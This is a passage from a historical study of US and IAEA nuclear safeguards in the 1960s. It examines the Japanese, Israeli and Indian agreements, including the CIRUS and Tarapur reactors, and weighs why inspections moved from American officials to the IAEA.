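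Some small items escaped both sets of inspectors. The agreement, like the text that the Board provisionally approved in 1960, exempted small stocks of nuclear material and a few reactors of Japan's choice below three megawatts. But these items could still be listed on the inventory, and the American rights were suspended for as long as they were listed. As worded, the agreement therefore allowed Japan to run a small American research reactor without inspection by anyone.

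Japan gained several other protections. The IAEA could not pass information about Japanese plants to Washington without Japan's consent, although it had to report any breach and send both governments the inventory every three months. The IAEA also paid for its own safeguards. Disputes could go to arbitration, which the 1958 agreement had not provided for, but the Board's decisions on breaches could take effect in the meantime. Changes to the IAEA's safeguards rules would apply only if the parties agreed, whereas in the JRR-3 agreement Japan had promised to follow whatever the Board decided.

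On pursuit, however, Japan ended up with stricter wording than in 1958. Section 8 required it to report any plutonium it produced using an item on the inventory, and the IAEA would then add that plutonium to the inventory. The same rule applied to any plutonium Japan made using the newly listed plutonium. The section therefore covered every later generation without naming them, subject to the IAEA's exemptions, so in practice Japan had accepted what it resisted in 1957.

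#### The American pledge

Section 2 extended the promise that Japanese critics had won in 1958. The United States again agreed not to use plutonium from Japan for any military purpose, and this time the IAEA would check. American officials had to keep records and submit reports on the plutonium, and IAEA inspectors had a right of access in the United States.

But the United States could move plutonium received from Japan to a plant without safeguards if it placed at least as much nuclear material under IAEA safeguards elsewhere. The parties agreed in advance that the IAEA would give any approval this needed, and that giving inspectors access to the substitute material instead of the plutonium would satisfy their right of access. Japan had no matching right to move American material into an uninspected plant of its own.

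There is a reasonable case for the substitution. Plutonium of similar quality is largely interchangeable, so the arrangement kept the same quantity under inspection and saved the United States from admitting inspectors to sensitive sites. The pledge still applied to the original plutonium, but an inspector could not have confirmed that the United States was keeping it out of weapons, which was what the critics had asked about. The terms were also far from equal in scope, since the IAEA could inspect American supplies throughout Japan, while in the United States this agreement covered only the plutonium Japan had sent and the material that stood in for it.

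#### If the agreement lapsed

The transfer was to last four years, and any of the three parties could end it earlier with six months' notice. The United States had only suspended its inspection rights, which would take effect again once the inventory stopped operating. If Japan left the IAEA's safeguards, American inspectors would therefore return.

The 1958 agreement ran for ten years from December 1958 and outlasted the transfer by about thirteen months, so American inspections could have resumed near the end of 1967 if the parties had made no other arrangements. In the long run they kept the IAEA in place. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* applied the agency's safeguards to a new US–Japan agreement signed in February 1968.

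### Who wanted the transfer

Both governments wanted the IAEA to take over, but Washington seems to have pushed harder. The clause in the 1958 agreement that committed them to discuss a transfer was already in the draft that the physicists criticised in 1956, and Japan did not invent it. The American agreement with Belgium, as printed by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, used nearly the same words about ending the agreement if talks failed. By January 1963 the State Department had promised Congress a "strenuous effort" to persuade its partners to accept IAEA safeguards, and the Japanese transfer followed within months.

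Japan had shown interest of its own much earlier. In October 1957 the American embassy in London reported that Japan appeared to want an early transfer to the IAEA of the safeguards in its agreement with Britain. Japan was still negotiating with Washington then, so this preference was not simply a reaction to American inspections under the 1958 agreement. In late August 1958 the Japanese foreign ministry prepared a paper on strengthening the IAEA's inspection machinery, and a few days later it cabled its representative in Vienna about this. The State Department had sent its Tokyo embassy a telegram about safeguards six days before the paper was dated, which suggests some American prompting but does not prove it.

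Japan was willing to let the IAEA do the inspecting, but it still wanted to buy research material directly from the United States. In June 1963, the month the Board approved the transfer, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to President Kennedy that the United States had encouraged Japan to get future supplies through the IAEA, but that the Japanese preferred to amend their bilateral agreement. The amendment removed the fixed ceiling on research quantities and let the two governments agree on the amounts.

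## The case for American inspectors

Some recipients wanted to keep American inspectors. Israel put off transferring inspections to the IAEA for years, and in 1963 India wanted to keep open the option of a continuing American role in inspecting its first power station. The US Atomic Energy Commission also had practical reasons to do the inspections itself. By the early 1960s its officials publicly supported the IAEA, so the best arguments for direct inspection come from how the Commission worked and from the difficulties that American witnesses admitted to Congress.

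### How the Commission checked its own material

The Commission shipped the fuel and also inspected it, so it could compare what a recipient reported with what it knew it had sent. A description that its staff wrote in July 1965, printed by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, sets out a typical inspection, usually of a research reactor:

1. Staff compared the recipient's reports with the Commission's own records. They listed any differences, and any processing losses that looked too large, for the inspectors to resolve on the spot.
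2. About three weeks ahead, the Commission usually asked the American embassy to notify the host government.
3. At the reactor, inspectors counted the unused fuel elements and, where they could, matched serial numbers to the shipping documents. They scanned some elements with a gamma-ray spectrometer, which measures enriched uranium by the radiation it gives off.
4. They counted the used elements in storage and looked for Cerenkov radiation, a glow that shows the fuel has been in a working reactor.
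5. They usually could not measure the fuel inside a running reactor directly. They looked for indirect signs, such as the temperature and flow of the cooling water and the position of the control rods.
6. At laboratories and fuel plants, they weighed material and took samples home for the Commission's own laboratories to analyse.

The last check was a full analysis of what the used fuel contained, done when it was reprocessed, often in the United States. For fuel that returned to the United States, the Commission could use its own staff and instruments to verify it both before and after use.

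Washington would lose some of this knowledge by transferring inspections to the IAEA. In April 1965 Congressman Melvin Price asked whether the United States would get a complete report on inspections of Israel's reactor once the IAEA took over. Charles Thomas of the State Department replied, "That is not the intention." The United States would learn only what the IAEA told its Board.

Used fuel raised a second problem, discussed at an earlier hearing, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *United States Policy Toward the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1962). Congressman Craig Hosmer asked how the United States would stop IAEA inspectors from following returned fuel into American reprocessing plants, which also served the weapons programme. Henry Smyth, the US representative to the IAEA, called this "a real difficulty". It was one reason his advisory committee had recommended transfers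 only "wherever practical". American inspectors could follow the fuel into those plants without that risk. This was a strong argument for the United States, but it depended on the exemption from inspection that India objected to. The 1963 agreement with Japan avoided the problem by letting the United States offer substitute material for inspection.

The third argument was that the United States could punish a country that cheated by cutting off its supplies. Under a 1963 agreement, India was to buy enriched uranium from the United States for 25 years for its planned power station at Tarapur, so losing that supply would hurt India. Sterling Cole, who had by then left the IAEA, told the 1962 hearing that this penalty would come too late. If American inspectors found that a country had diverted material, Washington could stop helping that country and publicise the finding, but it could not stop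 the diversion. The IAEA could take the case to the United Nations Security Council.

Cole was right that a fuel embargo cannot recover plutonium that a government has already taken. But the Security Council was a doubtful remedy during the Cold War, when either superpower could veto action against a friendly country. The better answer to the third argument is that a supplier can stop selling without having its own inspectors. After Japan's transfer, the United States still controlled future fuel sales but could no longer act on its own inspectors' findings.

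### What recipients held against the IAEA

According to Ozga, a 1962 memorandum by the American official J. Robert Schaetzel gave four reasons why recipients were wary of the IAEA. They thought it was technically unqualified, badly administered and a political tool of the Cold War. They also feared it might become "an inadvertent cover for espionage activities by inspectors of undesirable nationality". The memorandum is an American summary of foreign opinion, and Ozga's account of it does not link any complaint to a particular government. Other evidence supports parts of the summary.

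The doubts about the IAEA's competence were reasonable in 1962. Its rules did not yet cover large reactors, and it had done very little inspecting. Even by April 1965 it had inspected only about twenty facilities in eleven countries, nearly all small reactors. Smyth thought the inspectors were competent but said the agency still needed accountants and the real test would come with large power stations.

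India raised a similar doubt about Tarapur. James Ramey, a member of the Commission, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1963 that the United States wanted the IAEA to take primary responsibility for the safeguards. India wanted to keep open the possibility of American involvement during a trial period, while the IAEA tested its new rules for large reactors. It had agreed in principle to a transfer, so it was asking for American help during the change rather than for American inspectors permanently. The request is still surprising, because India had complained so strongly about foreign control.

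The complaint about administration also had some basis. Smyth said countries chose bilateral agreements more because of the IAEA's red tape than cost. Ozga reports that Norway, which received help through the IAEA, found the agency's proposed safeguards an unpleasant complication. Norway said they would create extra work and could make it harder to move material between reactors. American safeguards also involved records and visits, so some of this burden would have remained whoever inspected.

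The Cold War had affected the IAEA. Thomas recalled that its members approved the 1961 rules only after "vigorous political conflicts". By February 1965 these conflicts had eased enough for the Board to approve the revised rules unanimously.

Thomas said many IAEA members worried that inspectors would steal commercial secrets. The Commission replied that anyone selling a reactor abroad had to assume that whatever an inspector could see was already public. That was a fair answer for a standard American export, but less so for a country developing its own designs. For other governments, the fear of spying depended on which country an inspector came from, and Israel is the best-documented example.

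### Israel and the reactor at Nahal Soreq

The United States supplied the fuel for a five-megawatt research reactor at Nahal Soreq under a 1955 agreement with Israel. By 1965 the agreement allowed Israel up to ten kilograms of uranium-235. It initially ran for five years, and the two governments then extended it several times for short periods.

The United States used the short extensions to press Israel to accept IAEA safeguards. Seaborg told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 29 April 1965 that Washington had agreed only to short periods while it was trying to persuade Israel, and that it had done the same with other countries, which he did not name. Once Israel accepted the safeguards, Washington was willing to extend the agreement for ten years.

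Price had seen a 1964 Israeli press report that gave one reason for Israel's reluctance. A country could formally reject an inspector, but according to the report, Israel feared that unfriendly IAEA members would propose a series of inspectors it would have to refuse, to embarrass it by making it look as if it were avoiding inspection altogether.

The fear was plausible. When Price asked where the IAEA's inspectors came from, Smyth listed eleven countries, including the Soviet Union, Hungary and Pakistan, which did not recognise Israel. Smyth said the IAEA consulted governments informally so that they would not have to object formally, and the revised rules made consultation explicit. The Commission supported this right but did not think a country should be able to restrict inspections to its closest friends. Using an American inspector would have avoided the problem for Israel.

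In the summer of 1964 Israel agreed to a nine-month extension. Under the plan, the agreement would then expire and Israel would get its fuel and its inspectors through the IAEA. The Israeli press suggested that the United States had forced the government to accept. Asked about this, Thomas said pressure was "a difficult word to define" but that American negotiators had made "a very firm case".

In December, Israel asked to change the plan so that it could keep buying fuel directly from the United States while still letting the IAEA inspect. Washington agreed because its policy required only that inspections move to the IAEA. The resulting amendment extended the agreement to April 1975 and committed both governments to promptly ask the IAEA to take over the safeguards. The old agreement expired on 11 April 1965, before Congress had finished its review, so Israel promised to keep treating the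 American supplies as subject to the old terms.

Israel's choice shows that a government could favor "bilateral agreements" because it wanted American uranium, without also wanting American inspectors. Holifield, the Joint Committee's chairman, said in 1962 that many foreign governments preferred such agreements. Leland Haworth of the Commission agreed that many countries had more confidence in the bilateral channel, but he was talking about who supplied the material. Japan also preferred to buy directly from the United States after agreeing to IAEA inspection. There is evidence that Israel preferred both American fuel and American inspectors, but only its preference for the fuel lasted through the negotiations.

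### Why Americans "visited" Dimona

Israel had a second reactor, built with French help near Dimona in the Negev Desert. Historians widely believe that it produced the plutonium for Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons. Myron Kratzer, who ran the Commission's international division, described it at the 1965 hearing as a test reactor of about 20 megawatts at an Israeli research institution. The congressman who had asked about Israel's reactors then moved on to inspections in the United States.

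American officials' trips to Dimona during the 1960s were called visits. The United States had no right to inspect the reactor, which it had not supplied, because its agreement with Israel covered only American supplies. A visitor, unlike an inspector under a safeguards agreement, can enter only with the host's permission. The host can choose the date and route, and can decline to invite the visitor again. By accepting visits, Israel could reassure an important ally without conceding that anyone had a right to inspect Dimona.

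The American visits to Dimona therefore show that Israel was willing to give a friendly government some access on its own terms, not that it would have accepted American inspectors there. Moving the inspections at Nahal Soreq to the IAEA did not change those terms, because the transfer did not cover Dimona, even though its reactor was about four times as powerful as the one at Nahal Soreq.

### What a recipient gained from a friendly inspector

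The clearest advantage of American inspectors was discretion. An IAEA inspector who found a violation had to tell the Director General, who would convene the Board immediately. The Board would call on the country to correct the violation, and would report the case to every IAEA member and to the Security Council. An American inspector reported only to the US government, which could raise a problem privately and weigh it against the rest of its relationship with the country. This would appeal to an ally, but it made the safeguards less reliable, since Washington might have reasons to keep quiet.

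Friendly relations could also end while the material was still in the country. In January 1965, an American inspector was well received in Indonesia and accounted for all of its roughly three kilograms of American enriched uranium. When Senator Albert Gore raised the possibility of a break in diplomatic relations at the hearing that year, Seaborg could not say what it would mean for the agreement. An IAEA inspector's access would at least not have depended on relations between Washington and Jakarta.

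It is harder to show that American inspectors protected commercial secrets. They would learn little from a reactor that an American company had designed, but a country with its own designs might prefer an inspector from a country that was not a commercial rival.

The evidence on leniency is mixed too. Ozga reports that Cole accused the United States of letting recipients make their own rules, and that its agreements became gradually weaker. The Commission usually gave three weeks' notice, whereas two of the IAEA's first three inspections at the Yankee power station came without warning. But Yankee was far larger than the reactors American inspectors usually saw abroad, and the Commission said it followed the IAEA's criteria for how often to inspect. The IAEA could also be more lenient, as when it cancelled its safeguards on Japan's JRR-3 reactor because the quantities were too small.

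An alliance with the United States brought benefits beyond inspections, but Israel did not need American inspectors to get American help. The two countries were jointly paying for a $340,000 study of a reactor that would produce electricity and fresh water, and Ramey said there was "no question" that the IAEA would safeguard any reactor built under that project.

For other governments, closeness to Washington was a political liability. Cole said that foreign officials had told him privately that they would rather deal with the United States, which would respond quickly and generously, but would choose the IAEA because it was unwise at home to seem indebted to any one government. Holifield had heard that most countries were reluctant to use the IAEA, though he accepted that some neutral states feared being accused of siding with imperialism. Both accounts are second-hand, but they suggest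 that the same official could find American help more convenient and the IAEA easier to defend in public.

### How long American inspections lasted

American inspections continued well after the first transfer, Japan's in 1963. Ozga, citing Donnelly and Rather's *United States agreements for cooperation in atomic energy* (1976), reports that the Commission's inspectors made 52 inspections in five countries in 1969.

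Slow negotiations could also have kept the old arrangements in place, so the figure does not show that five governments preferred American inspectors. The transfers are equally weak evidence of what recipients wanted. Twelve countries had completed one by April 1965, but by then the United States was making IAEA safeguards a condition of renewing its agreements.

The evidence therefore does not support the claim that recipients generally wanted multilateral inspectors. Japan showed early interest in them, Israel accepted them under pressure, and India wanted American involvement while the IAEA gained experience. Many recipients clearly preferred to buy from the United States, but far fewer left evidence of which inspectors they wanted.

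## Whether India's objection was a principle or a bargaining position

India told the IAEA and the British that safeguards were unfair as long as they bound only recipients, but it did not always hold to this when it wanted a reactor. In 1956 it agreed with Canada to build CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay, and accepted almost no checks on it. But in 1963 it signed an agreement to buy the Tarapur power station from the United States and accepted inspections much like those in Japan.

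### What each explanation would predict

If India was acting on principle, it should have refused one-sided inspections even when it had a lot to lose by refusing, and asked for equal treatment even when it had nothing material to gain. But India's position in March 1960 was narrower than a demand for universal inspection. It could accept temporary safeguards on enriched uranium and plutonium, but not on equipment or natural uranium. A government following that rule would have resisted inspectors at CIRUS, which ran on natural uranium. At Tarapur, it would have let them count the enriched fuel but objected to safeguards on the reactors.

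If the objection was a way to get better terms, we would expect India to have held firm when a supplier needed the sale, given way when offered enough in return, and used each concession as a precedent for the next deal.

If India was protecting a weapons option, it should have cared most about plutonium. It would have kept at least one reactor and one reprocessing plant free of inspectors, but could have accepted inspection of everything else. It would also have preferred a vague promise of peaceful use to one that defined its terms.

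### How Canada settled for India's word

Histories of CIRUS usually say that Canada asked for safeguards in 1956 and India offered a promise of peaceful use instead. India may also have hinted that the Soviet Union would help if Canada would not. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records a less contentious version from Harry Williamson of the Canadian embassy in Washington. He told an American official that the two countries had negotiated the original agreement before anyone stressed safeguards, and that Canada then found it could not add them when the two sides discussed fuel.

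Canada and India settled the fuel question in a letter from the Canadian High Commissioner to Nehru, dated 6 February 1960. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India promised to use them, and any plutonium made from them, only for peaceful purposes. India's own atomic energy commission would keep the records, inspect itself and physically count the elements once a year. If Canada asked, the two countries would carry out a joint audit and write the report together.

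The audit was to cover only plutonium from the Canadian fuel elements. According to the same paragraph, this was impossible because CIRUS would also burn Indian fuel and nobody could tell which plutonium came from which fuel. As a substitute, India could offer Canada an equivalent amount of plutonium at a fair market price. Canada also had the first option to buy, for peaceful uses only, any plutonium India did not want to keep. Neither provision required India to give up any plutonium.

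Williamson said the Canadians gave way because India would otherwise have finished the reactor alone and loaded it entirely with Indian fuel. They feared that the reactor would then fail and damage Canada's reputation. The threat was credible because by March 1963 India was operating CIRUS and had made fuel elements for it, as Seaborg told Congress in a letter printed by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

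This looks like hard bargaining, because Canada had committed its prestige to the project and India had an alternative. Bhabha also tried to reuse the result with the Americans. He told them that Canada and India had found a formula for verifying the fuel rods, and indicated that similar wording might suit the United States. The American official told Williamson that it would not.

The letter is harder to reconcile with a principle of equal treatment. India obtained lighter checks but no right to inspect anything in Canada, and the only reciprocal promise concerned plutonium that Canada might buy. The terms do fit India's narrower position on natural uranium and equipment, but India did not set out that position in full until seven weeks after the letter. It may have been publicly defending terms it had just secured privately.

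Both governments wanted to keep the letter quiet. Williamson said that Bhabha had wanted to keep it from his own government, but the Canadians insisted on an exchange between governments. Canada's foreign ministry had not been informed either, because Bhabha had negotiated the terms with the head of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the state reactor company. This secrecy is odd if India's objection was a matter of principle, though Bhabha may have thought that the letter conceded too much by letting Canadians take part in an audit at all.

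The United States was also lenient over CIRUS. The reactor ran on natural uranium and used heavy water to slow its neutrons without absorbing many of them. The US Atomic Energy Commission supplied heavy water in return for a pledge of peaceful use, with no inspections. Sarkar reports deliveries of ten tons in 1955 and twenty in 1956, outside any agreement for cooperation. She says they were for a different reactor, ZERLINA, but her list of abbreviations expands CIRUS as "Canada-India Reactor with US heavy water". The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, hoped the sale would lead to wider cooperation, but he was soon complaining to Eisenhower about India's objections to safeguards.

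### The plutonium and the explosion of 1974

India built a reprocessing plant near the CIRUS reactor to recover the reactor's plutonium, using blueprints sold by the American firm Vitro International. No safeguards applied to the plant, because India had built it itself. Sarkar points out that the sale caused no controversy at the time.

On 18 May 1974 India set off an underground nuclear explosion at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from CIRUS. India called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, a test of technology that might be used for work such as excavation. On that argument, it had kept its word to Canada and the United States. Canada disagreed and suspended its nuclear cooperation. According to *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* (Sarkar, 2013), the French atomic energy commission sent its Indian counterpart a telegram of congratulations, while the French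 foreign ministry began renegotiating France's nuclear contracts with India.

Tighter wording might not have settled the matter. The much more detailed Tarapur agreement defined an atomic weapon as a device whose "principal purpose" was to be a weapon or to help develop one. India could have argued that a device for moving earth fell outside that definition. Inspectors with a right to count the plutonium could at least have reported that some was missing, but CIRUS had no such inspectors.

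The explosion shows that the lack of inspections at CIRUS mattered, but not that India had refused them in order to build a bomb. India could have kept that option open for one reason and used it later for another. In the eighteen years between the agreement with Canada and the explosion, Nehru and Bhabha died, India lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its own bomb in 1964.

India also had a civil reason to want the plutonium. It had little uranium but a great deal of thorium, which cannot start a chain reaction alone. In 1958 Bhabha presented a three-stage plan. Reactors burning natural uranium would make plutonium, a second set of reactors would run on that plutonium, and a third would run on thorium. Pursuit could have put much of this programme under inspection, and Bhabha had complained in 1956 that the IAEA's rules led to "an infinite chain of control".

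Even so, some American officials suspected a military purpose well before the explosion. Sarkar reports that in June 1961 the American embassy in New Delhi thought that Bhabha and the defence minister, Krishna Menon, wanted nuclear weapons and were "maybe working towards that end". The embassy also knew that India was worried about China's programme. Washington's own attitude was unsettled. That September the State Department's head of policy planning, George McGhee, proposed helping India to test a device before China did, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk rejected the idea.

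Sarkar thinks India's leaders deliberately kept the programme's purpose ambiguous so that it could serve both development and defence. If she is right, it may be a mistake to look for a single motive behind India's refusal of inspections, because keeping inspectors out protected the thorium plan, India's independence and a possible bomb.

### The tender for Tarapur

When Britain decided in 1960 to insist on safeguards for the power station, Bhabha asked whether this would make some firms less willing to bid. The exchange appears in *Indian atomic power station*, an archive's summary of a British record. His question suggests that he was thinking about competition for the contract as well as the principle.

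India first designed the project around natural uranium, which would have spared it from relying on the United States for fuel. Charles Thomas of the State Department told the Joint Committee in September 1963 that an American company, probably Westinghouse, had asked India to consider reactors that used enriched uranium, and that India had agreed as a courtesy. Two British groups, one French group and three American companies then bid, though one of the American companies made only a general proposal. The Canadians also sent a proposal. The two lowest bids were American, the French bid was next, and General Electric won the contract.

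Sarkar finds that India passed over a French offer of reactors without safeguards and chose American ones that came with inspectors, because the American loan was so favourable. (She attributes the loan to the Export-Import Bank, but the hearing shows that it came from the Agency for International Development, or AID.) This is strong evidence against the view that India would refuse one-sided inspections whatever it was offered in return. It doesn't show how large an inducement India needed, since the American bid was also cheaper.

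The terms were certainly generous:

- AID would lend up to $80 million for the dollar costs of the station. India had 40 years to repay, could wait up to ten years before starting, and paid a fee of three-quarters of one per cent a year. On the full sum, that came to $600,000 a year.
- The United States would sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed for 25 years, up to a net 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235. No earlier American agreement had promised a foreign reactor its long-term fuel supply in this way.
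- India could take the first load of fuel on credit, paying only interest for ten years and repaying the capital over the next ten. It would pay for replacement fuel on delivery, at about $3.2 million a year.

In return, India had to run Tarapur only on American fuel and plutonium made from that fuel. AID also would not sign the loan until the two governments had concluded an agreement for cooperation, which under American practice included safeguards.

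AID's supervision was also intrusive. The agency would approve India's contract with General Electric and its choice of consulting engineers, and it would audit the project on site. Smyth told the committee that India had a general concern about admitting foreign inspectors, including a possible invasion of its sovereignty. Yet India agreed to let American officials check on an American loan. One possible reason is that a lender's checks do not imply that the borrower might be building a bomb.

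### How the negotiators dealt with the objection

Senator John Pastore, the Joint Committee's chairman, wrote to Seaborg in February 1963, several months into the negotiations between the two governments. He had learned that the agreement might promise only "sympathetic consideration" of IAEA safeguards, and he called this "pussyfooting". He argued that the United States, which was about to finance the project, should require India to accept IAEA inspection once the agency was ready. Bhabha came to Washington in March for more talks. By the end of June the negotiators had agreed on firmer wording, and Ramey later said they had received "a little help from the Joint Committee".

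The loan may not have been India's only reason to compromise. The talks began in mid-1962, and war with China broke out that October. India wanted American support after its defeat.

The hardest disagreement to settle was over India's old objection to safeguards on equipment. The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971), which reprints the 1963 agreement, shows how the negotiators worked around it. In Article VI, India stated "in contrast to the position of the United States" that it accepted safeguards on the equipment only because the station would run entirely on American fuel, so safeguards on the fuel would cover the reactors anyway.

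This reservation did not keep inspectors out of Tarapur, but it prevented the agreement from setting a precedent for safeguards on other reactors, particularly any that burned Indian uranium. It also tied India's consent on equipment to the American fuel supply, which mattered when the United States later cut off that supply.

India also asked for a promise that had no cash value. Either government could end the agreement if the two failed to agree on how to bring in the IAEA. The United States promised not to use this right unless its other partners had widely accepted IAEA safeguards or terms like India's. According to Smyth, who had helped to negotiate the agreement, India felt strongly that it should not be the only country under IAEA safeguards. He told Congress that he recognised "the justice of the Indian position".

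The Americans refused to count Euratom among those partners, and Smyth called this "a difficult point". A government that cared only about credit and fuel would have had little reason to argue over who inspected Euratom members such as Belgium. But India was now comparing itself with other recipients, whereas in 1960 it had wanted the great powers to accept the same system. The 1963 agreement left American weapons plants as closed to inspectors as before.

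### What the Americans could inspect

From 25 October 1963, when the agreement took effect, the right to inspect belonged to the United States. American officials could check:

- the design of the station, any significant change to it, and the design of other Indian plants that would handle its fuel or plutonium;
- monthly reports on all nuclear material at the station and on how the station was running, with any loss reported as soon as India discovered it;
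- the station itself, and any Indian plant that converted, fabricated or reprocessed fuel, while material from Tarapur was there.

The American officials could take their own measurements and, where relevant, visit other places or question people. India could send its own staff along, and the United States had to consult India before choosing its officials. The agreement called these visits "periodic exchanges of visits between the Parties" and gave Indian officials the same access, though this was mostly a courtesy because every plant on the list was in India.

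American witnesses told Congress that these safeguards were the same in substance as those in other power agreements. In some respects India got better terms than Japan had in 1958. Surplus material would stay at Tarapur unless both governments agreed otherwise, whereas the US Atomic Energy Commission could choose where Japan stored its idle material. India could reprocess Tarapur's fuel at home if both governments decided that safeguards would work there, whereas the Commission alone decided whether a plant was acceptable for reprocessing Japan's fuel.

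India could also remove plutonium or enriched uranium from the agreement by substituting an equal amount of the same type. It only had to give notice and agree on how to measure the two amounts. It could then reprocess the plutonium it had removed without opening the reprocessing plant to Americans. Similarly, the later agreement with Japan let the United States keep IAEA inspectors out of its own sensitive plants.

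The agreement covered only Tarapur and the material that passed through it. Most American power agreements also set terms for a country's future projects, but Smyth noted that any other joint project with India would need new arrangements. The agreement did not cover CIRUS, and it covered the reprocessing plant only if Tarapur's fuel went there.

Senator Albert Gore raised the danger of an Indian bomb at the hearing. He said India lived in the shadow of China, and asked whether the new test ban treaty would provide extra protection. Ramey replied that it would add to India's obligations, since it banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not ban underground tests, and India's 1974 explosion was underground.

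### Whether India accepted IAEA safeguards in 1963

Some accounts have India accepting IAEA safeguards in 1963, while others hold that the agreement merely allowed for them. The text falls between the two. In Article VIII the governments agreed "in principle" to ask the IAEA to take over "at a suitable time", and then set out the steps:

1. The IAEA had to adopt safeguards for reactors as large as Tarapur's. Its Board had provisionally approved such rules in June 1963.
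2. At a time they both agreed on, India and the United States would consult on whether the new rules were "generally consistent" with their own.
3. If the rules were consistent, the two governments would ask the IAEA for a three-party agreement.
4. India could delay the start until the station was running reliably at full power. The agreement defined this as a year after its first hundred continuous hours at full power, not counting long shutdowns.

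India had therefore made a conditional promise to ask for IAEA inspectors, but had not yet accepted any. Ramey accurately described it to Congress as "a positive requirement to negotiate". But India had a say in the timing and final terms, and if the two sides deadlocked, either could end the whole agreement. The United States could do so only if its other partners had widely accepted similar safeguards, and only after giving India time to find another source of power.

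The IAEA's Board approved the request on 25 February 1970, a few months after Tarapur began commercial operation. The three parties signed the transfer agreement on 27 January 1971, and it took effect that day. By then the United States had held the inspection rights for more than seven years, although the station was under construction for most of that time. India did not refuse to carry out its promise, and the dates are consistent with its right to wait for full power.

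The transfer gave the IAEA the inspection rights that the United States had held under the 1963 agreement, so India did not have to accept the IAEA's standard rules unchanged. The first inventory listed the two General Electric reactors and about 83 tonnes of enriched uranium. India thus accepted IAEA safeguards on equipment in practice, while its written reservation remained in force.

The terms on suspended American rights, notice to withdraw and peaceful use of the station's plutonium in the United States followed those in Japan's 1963 agreement, but this time both governments had the right to substitute material. That was more even-handed, though it did not open both countries' nuclear programmes to inspection.

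### Which explanations survive

India accepted American inspectors at Tarapur while American weapons plants stayed closed to inspection, even though a French alternative was available. That is inconsistent with an absolute refusal to be inspected on unequal terms, but much more consistent with India's narrower position of 1960. India resisted checks on a natural-uranium reactor, allowed them on enriched fuel, and put its disagreement about equipment in writing.

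Bargaining explains the difference between the two deals most directly. Canada feared for its reputation and had little to withhold, whereas the United States was offering cheap credit and 25 years of fuel. But almost any concession can be called bargaining afterwards. Bargaining also explains less well why India spent effort on Euratom and on other countries' acceptance of safeguards, unless its aim was to defend the deal at home.

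India's acceptance of safeguards at the Tarapur power station is also only weak evidence against the weapons explanation, because India still had a source of plutonium in CIRUS and a reprocessing plant, both free of inspectors. But India would have made the same choices if it only wanted to protect its thorium plan, or disliked foreign control of what it had built itself. Most likely, India believed its complaint about unequal treatment and was willing to give up part of it in a deal. By the early 1960s, a weapons option was a known benefit of refusing inspectors at CIRUS, but nothing here shows that it was the reason in 1956.

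Indian records could narrow down India's reasons for objecting. Plans for the reprocessing plant might show how much plutonium the reactor programme needed, and when. If India wanted the plutonium years before any civil reactor could use it, that would support the weapons explanation. The evaluation of the Tarapur bids might show whether officials put a price on avoiding safeguards, and Bhabha's letters to Nehru might show why he wanted to hide the Canadian terms.

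A reciprocal offer would have been the best test of whether India was objecting on principle. Britain had considered one in 1960. Canada could have offered Indian inspectors access to a similar Canadian reactor in exchange for proper inspections at CIRUS. If India had accepted, its complaint about equality would look sincere, and if it had refused, it would have had to give another reason for keeping inspectors out.

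## Why the United States handed inspections to the IAEA

Recipients' objections to American inspectors affected how long the handover to the IAEA took, and what the United States offered to get it, more than they affected the decision to hand over. The United States wrote the possibility of a transfer into its agreements as early as 1956, and many recipients resisted when it tried to carry out the transfers in the 1960s. This record fits poorly with the common account that recipients disliked having American officials in their reactors, so the United States passed the job to an international body they could accept.

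### The case for the recipients' influence

If complaints about American inspectors had driven the policy, we would expect American officials to have cited those complaints when they explained it. We would also expect recipients to have been the ones asking for transfers, and the loudest critics to have been among the first to sign.

The best support for this view comes from the Smyth committee, a panel of outside experts and officials that advised the State Department on the IAEA. The committee observed in its May 1962 report, printed by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, that many nations preferred to get help through the IAEA because help from a single nuclear power could carry "the flavor of paternalism and the hint of dependence". Newly developing countries were proud of their membership and wanted to negotiate as equals.

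But this passage is about nuclear assistance in general, and the committee added it after giving its own reasons for using the IAEA. In the same report, the committee wrote that many countries found the IAEA's inspection system hard to accept for political reasons. Henry Smyth, who chaired the committee, told Congress that August that he had never really understood the objection to inspection, since a prudent operator would bring in outsiders now and then to check the records anyway. He thought the objection to international inspectors was psychological and political, and hoped it could be overcome. Smyth was describing resistance to the IAEA itself, although the common account is that the United States turned to the IAEA to answer the recipients' complaints.

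Congress worried about the same resistance. At the August hearing David Toll, a lawyer on the Joint Committee's staff, asked Harlan Cleveland, the Assistant Secretary of State who had appointed the panel, whether Washington left the choice to each recipient country. Toll thought that if it did, most would stay with bilateral arrangements and the IAEA would suffer. He would have had little reason to fear this if recipients were pressing for the change. Some foreign officials had told Sterling Cole, the IAEA's former head, that they would choose the agency, but they were talking about where to get help.

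The order of the transfers also counts against the common account. Japan, which had shown an early interest in IAEA inspection, signed first, in 1963, and India, the loudest critic, signed more than seven years later.

Officials testifying to Congress had reason to present the handover as American policy rather than a concession to foreign complaints, which weakens their testimony as evidence. But in private, they also planned for resistance. When administration officials argued internally about the transfers, as described below, they assumed that many governments had misgivings about the IAEA.

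### A plan older than most of the complaints

Another explanation, which Seaborg gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in April 1965, is that Washington had always meant to pass inspections to an international agency. He said that bilateral safeguards had been an interim measure and that American agreements had included a promise to consult on turning them over since 1956.

Seaborg was speaking nine years later, when it suited him to describe the transfers as the logical end of a long policy. But there is evidence from the time, because the clause was already in the draft that Japanese physicists criticised in October 1956, before the IAEA existed. Cole also remembered the bilateral arrangements as a stopgap.

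Seaborg explained the transfer from a supplier's point of view. He argued that no single country could prevent the spread of nuclear weapons by inspecting only its own exports. He also said that a multilateral system would be more efficient and objective than a set of bilateral ones, and that it might prepare the way for wider arms control. He did not mention any recipient's dislike of American inspectors.

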